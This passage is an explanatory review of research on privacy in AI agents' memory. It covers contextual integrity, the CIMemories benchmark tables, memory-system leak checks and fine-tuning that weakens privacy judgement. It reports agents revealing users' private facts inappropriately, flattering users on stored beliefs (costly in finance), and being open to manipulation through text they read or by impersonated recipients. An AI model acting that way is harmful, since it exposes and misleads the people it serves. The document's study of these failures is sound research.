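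A doctor choosing a medicine needs to know that a patient has diabetes, but a landlord negotiating a lease does not. The terms on which information is shared, called the transmission principle, also matter. A patient tells a doctor in confidence, so the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Taheri and colleagues argue that an agent's memory changes these terms, because something a user said for one task becomes available for all later ones.

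An agent can fail by revealing a protected fact to a user's landlord or by withholding it from the user's doctor. Differential privacy limits what a querier can learn about the fact whether or not they ought to know it, so it treats the doctor and the landlord alike. Contextual integrity distinguishes between them, but it doesn't set a numerical limit, and people disagree about many of the norms it relies on.

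### Necessary and inappropriate facts in one memory

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test that counts both kinds of failure. It has 10 fictional users, each with about 147 attributes in areas such as finance, health and housing. Each user also has about 46 tasks with a named recipient, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan or explaining symptoms to an emergency room.

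GPT-5 labeled which attributes each task required and which would be inappropriate to share, from the perspective of three kinds of people: one who guards privacy closely, one who weighs it against benefits, and one who is unconcerned. A label was kept only if it was the same from all three perspectives every time. The average task had about 7 necessary attributes and 84 inappropriate ones, leaving about 56 without an agreed label.

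For each task, the model under test received all of a user's memories and made five attempts at writing a message to the recipient. Another model checked which attributes the messages stated in full. The violation rate is the share of attributes that the model revealed inappropriately at least once across all tasks and attempts. Completeness is the average share of necessary attributes that a message included.

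| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The violation rate counts an attribute if the model revealed it inappropriately even once, so a rate of 69 per cent doesn't mean that 69 per cent of messages revealed something inappropriate. The average attribute was inappropriate in about 26 tasks, and five attempts at each gave the model about 130 opportunities to reveal it. If the probability were the same every time, 0.9 per cent per message would produce Qwen's result, and 0.2 per cent would produce GPT-5's. Rare mistakes accumulate with use. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per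 cent after 40.

In one of the serious mistakes, a message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. More often, models chose the right subject but included too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82 per cent of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14 per cent of those it should have withheld.

Mireshghallah and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to include only necessary information. In a stricter prompt, they told it to put privacy above everything else and leave out anything it could. Violations fell, but so did completeness, because the model wrote less and left out facts that the recipient needed. A prompt that stressed finishing the task raised both.

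The paper calls this trade-off fundamental, but some of its other results suggest that it isn't fixed. GPT-5 had fewer violations and higher completeness than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of two versions of a Qwen model, the one that reasoned before answering had fewer violations and nearly the same completeness.

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, reports similar, more recent results. Agents violated the norms in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and those that did more of the task often committed more violations.

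### Counting answers that are helpful and leak-free

Separate scores for privacy and helpfulness don't show how often an agent achieves both in the same answer. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues therefore counted the answers that a judge rated as good and that contained no inappropriate detail. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote messages for 729 tasks using several memory systems. In one configuration, a language model also checked each retrieved memory and passed on sensitive information only if the task clearly needed it.

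| Memory system | Tasks with a leak | Helpful answers | Helpful and leak-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Recent history in the prompt | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 62.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the check | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

On the combined measure, a system with no memory scored higher than every system that lacked the check. The measure counts any answer with an inappropriate detail as a complete failure, however minor the detail. Users wouldn't necessarily be better off without memory, since two thirds of the answers without it were unhelpful.

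The check nearly halved the number of tasks with a leak and lowered helpfulness by about five percentage points. Among helpful answers, the share without a leak rose from 41 to 66 per cent. This is a good trade-off on average, though more than half of all answers still failed the combined test. The researchers didn't compare the judges' ratings with human ratings, and they tested the check with only one memory system.

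### Changing what the agent brings up

A developer can also leave the memories in the prompt and change how the agent talks about them. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* tested this with 300 simulated users, each based on a real respondent's record from the US Census Bureau. The users had 80 sessions with an agent that summarised each session. Leakage was the share of 24 personal attributes that a model could correctly infer from all the summaries, with less weight on attributes that overlap. The software kept summaries in every condition, but only some agents could read them during the conversation.

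Across four models, access to memory raised leakage from 53 to 59 per cent, largely because users confirmed or didn't correct details the agent brought up. Memory also improved the replies. The researchers then tried several remedies on two of the models. In the table, coherence measures how well replies carry forward what the user said in earlier sessions, and both quality scores run from 1 to 5.

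| Condition | Helpfulness | Coherence | Replies that mention an attribute | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% | 53% |
| Memory | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% | 58% |
| Memory, user's messages anonymised | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% | 49% |
| Memory, summaries anonymised | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% | 51% |
| Memory, instruction about replies | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% | 53% |

The instruction barred the agent from stating, assuming or asking to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it, but let it draw on what the user had asked for, tried or preferred. This removed the added leakage and kept all of the gain in helpfulness and about three quarters of the gain in coherence. It also suits the way Taheri and colleagues' participants described their disabilities. For example, if a user had asked for a place without stairs before, an agent could suggest one again without mentioning a wheelchair.

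This change is effective and reduces helpfulness only slightly, but it solves a narrower problem than readers may assume from the table. Leakage here means what someone could infer after obtaining the summaries, not what a querier could learn from the replies. Someone with the summaries could still infer more than half of the attributes, partly because many have only a few possible values. The instruction also works only if the model follows it, and 12 per cent of replies still mentioned an attribute.

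### When less memory gives better answers

Withholding memories doesn't always make answers worse. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested models on 200 questions that called for a neutral answer, with the user's beliefs or traits stored in memory. The median model inappropriately went along with the user in at least one of three attempts on 98 per cent of the questions. Failures were most common on financial questions, where flattery can cost users money. The researchers had searched for cases that provoke this behaviour, but turning memory off reduced it substantially.

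Organising memories better doesn't seem to be enough. When Hannoon and colleagues grouped memories by subject, fewer of them intruded on unrelated questions, but the rate of undue agreement fell only from 96.5 to about 95 per cent. Leaving out a stored opinion that has no bearing on the question is better for both privacy and answer quality.

Memory also adds little to tasks that don't depend on personal facts. In one of the *HEAMS* tests, agents solved a series of science, mathematics and programming problems and could use what they had stored from earlier ones. Agents with the best memory system scored only 1.3 percentage points higher than agents with no memory. This fits the small gains in task completion in MemJoin and the low quality scores for raw memories in the DP-MemView tests.

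The hard part is choosing which memories to withhold. The similarity threshold that caused a 97 per cent failure rate on questions that needed a memory also eliminated intrusions and reduced undue agreement from 88 to 14 per cent. When a language model selected the memories instead, intrusions fell from 50 to 31 per cent and failures to use a helpful memory rose only from 19 to 27 per cent, but undue agreement hardly changed.

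With all memories in the prompt, GPT-5.2 let irrelevant ones intrude in 4 per cent of cases and failed to use helpful ones in 23 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 18 and 2 per cent. But across the 18 models, the two kinds of failure were only weakly related, which a simple trade-off wouldn't predict, so a developer may be able to reduce both.

### The model's judgement or an enforced bound

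Researchers disagree about how an agent should decide what to share. Mireshghallah and colleagues want models that reason better about context. A model can infer that an emergency doctor needs a list of medicines even if nobody wrote a rule for that case. Whoever writes a fixed rule has to anticipate the recipient, the purpose and the relevant facts, but an agent meets new combinations of these every day.

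But a model that shows good judgement on average may still reveal too much in its next reply. GPT-5 revealed different attributes when given the same prompt again, and its violation rate rose from 9.6 to 25.1 per cent over five attempts. Further training can also damage a model's judgement. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found this in six models, fine-tuning each one on 3,000 examples of ordinary office assistance. In one set of examples, the assistant looked through emails and files whenever they seemed useful. In the other, it did the same work equally well but asked for permission first.

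Neither training set contained a privacy violation, but the models that learned to act without asking became much worse at deciding what to share in unrelated situations. Their accuracy on a test of such decisions fell by an average of 70 per cent relative to its starting level, and by 15 per cent on CIMemories. Models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5 per cent.

Existing datasets had a similar but smaller effect. Training two models on empathetic conversations reduced their accuracy by 20 and 24 per cent, and training them on code that prints its internal variables reduced it by 19 and 20 per cent. Training on school mathematics problems did almost no harm. After training on empathetic conversations or customer support, the models' scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2 per cent, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

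These were older models, the newest being GPT-4.1. Some of the damage was preventable, since removing the most harmful tenth of the empathetic conversations reduced one model's loss from 24 to 15 per cent. Goel, Emde and colleagues also found no effect when they put up to 256 examples of the permissive behaviour in the prompt instead of training on them. The results don't show that judgement will always decay, but a developer would have to test it again after every round of training.

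Supporters of enforced bounds don't want the model that does the task to decide what to reveal. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues argue that such a model will use whatever helps it finish, and that text it reads can manipulate it. Liu's audience rule works the same way however persuasive the querier is, and the guarantee of differential privacy holds for any series of questions.

Neither kind of bound makes an exception for legitimate need. Under Liu's rule, an emergency doctor who wasn't present when the user mentioned a medicine can't receive that record. Under differential privacy, a strong guarantee against the doctor would make it nearly impossible to give them the exact dose. Both bounds also depend on someone's earlier judgement about which records reveal diabetes or who counts as a viewer. The check in *HEAMS* sits outside the agent, but a language model makes the decision, so it provides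 no guarantee.

Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about who is asking. If recipients are honest and varied, an agent that judges 99 per cent of requests correctly may serve its user better than a rigid rule. But an attacker can search for requests that the agent misjudges and use them repeatedly. Benchmarks like CIMemories mostly measure the honest case, so a good score is weak evidence of how an agent would handle an attacker.

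### Access in tiers

Tiered access combines the two approaches by setting different rules for different recipients. The owner gets exact answers. A recipient the owner has approved, such as a doctor, gets the records needed for a stated purpose. An unknown application gets generic or differentially private replies. Software enforces the boundaries between tiers, and the model uses its judgement only within them.

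The labels in CIMemories suggest why this could work. For the average task, all three perspectives agreed that 84 of the 147 attributes were inappropriate to share. A rule blocking those 84 would remove most of the risk without withholding anything the task needed. The model or the user would then have to decide only about the 56 attributes with no clear answer. If the model chose badly or an attacker took control of it, the loss would be limited to those 56. But real recipients don't come with such labels, and a mistake in drawing the boundary could withhold a necessary fact from every reply.

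Asking users about every unclear case would tire them. Four of the eight participants who discussed controls for individual messages with Taheri and colleagues didn't want them. Participants preferred to control which tasks could use a piece of information, who had access to it and how long the assistant kept it. Users also can't be expected to sort their memories by hand. Taheri and colleagues cite a study of 80 ChatGPT users in which the system had created 96 per cent of the stored memories without being asked. A practical system would therefore suggest a tier for each kind of record and ask the owner once for each new recipient.

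Tiers depend on the agent knowing who the recipient is. An attacker who poses as the doctor's office gets everything in the doctor's tier. Even a genuine recipient can pass information on to others. Emergencies are especially hard, because an agent that relaxes its rules in an emergency gives attackers a reason to invent one.

For a few facts, the owner can decide in advance whether the agent should disclose them. Someone with a severe nut allergy may want the agent to tell anyone who prepares their food, since a missed warning is far worse than a disclosure. If they would rather not reveal the allergy to a restaurant's ordering app, the agent could request the ingredients of every dish and choose a safe one itself. The order would still be evidence of the allergy, but much weaker than a direct statement.
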